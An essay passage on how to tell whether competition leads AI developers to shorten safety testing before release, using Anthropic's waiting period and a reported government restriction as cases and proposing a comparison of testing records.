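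The closest thing to a comparison comes from Anthropic, which waits 14 days on its own but thinks 60 to 90 would be right if the law made everyone wait. Its caution, the state of its technology and its view of the danger are the same in both cases, so competition is a natural explanation for the difference. However, Anthropic actually bears the 14-day delay, while the longer one is only a proposal. Even without rivals, a company may find it easier to recommend a long wait than to go through one.

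Better evidence would come from a change in competition unrelated to safety at the company being studied. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, which was close to such a change. If competition makes developers hurry, OpenAI should have tested its models for longer while its main rival was absent. But the government then restricted OpenAI's models too, so a change in OpenAI's testing could have been a response to the government.

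Records of how long each developer tested each model, and how close its rivals were to a release at the time, would help show whether competition reduces testing. Suppose a developer usually tests for 40 days, but for only 25 when a rival is about to release a model. Competition might have shortened testing by 15 days, or the model might have been easier to test. Safety work that doesn't delay a release, such as watching for misuse afterwards, is a useful comparison. If competition for speed is the cause, we would expect the developer to cut the tests that delay its release but not the other work. If it cuts both, it may instead be short of money or think the model is harmless.

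The developers already have these records. Evaluators embedded in several companies could collect them in the same form, along with the reasons executives gave at the time for each release date. They could then publish a comparison without revealing how anyone trains a model.
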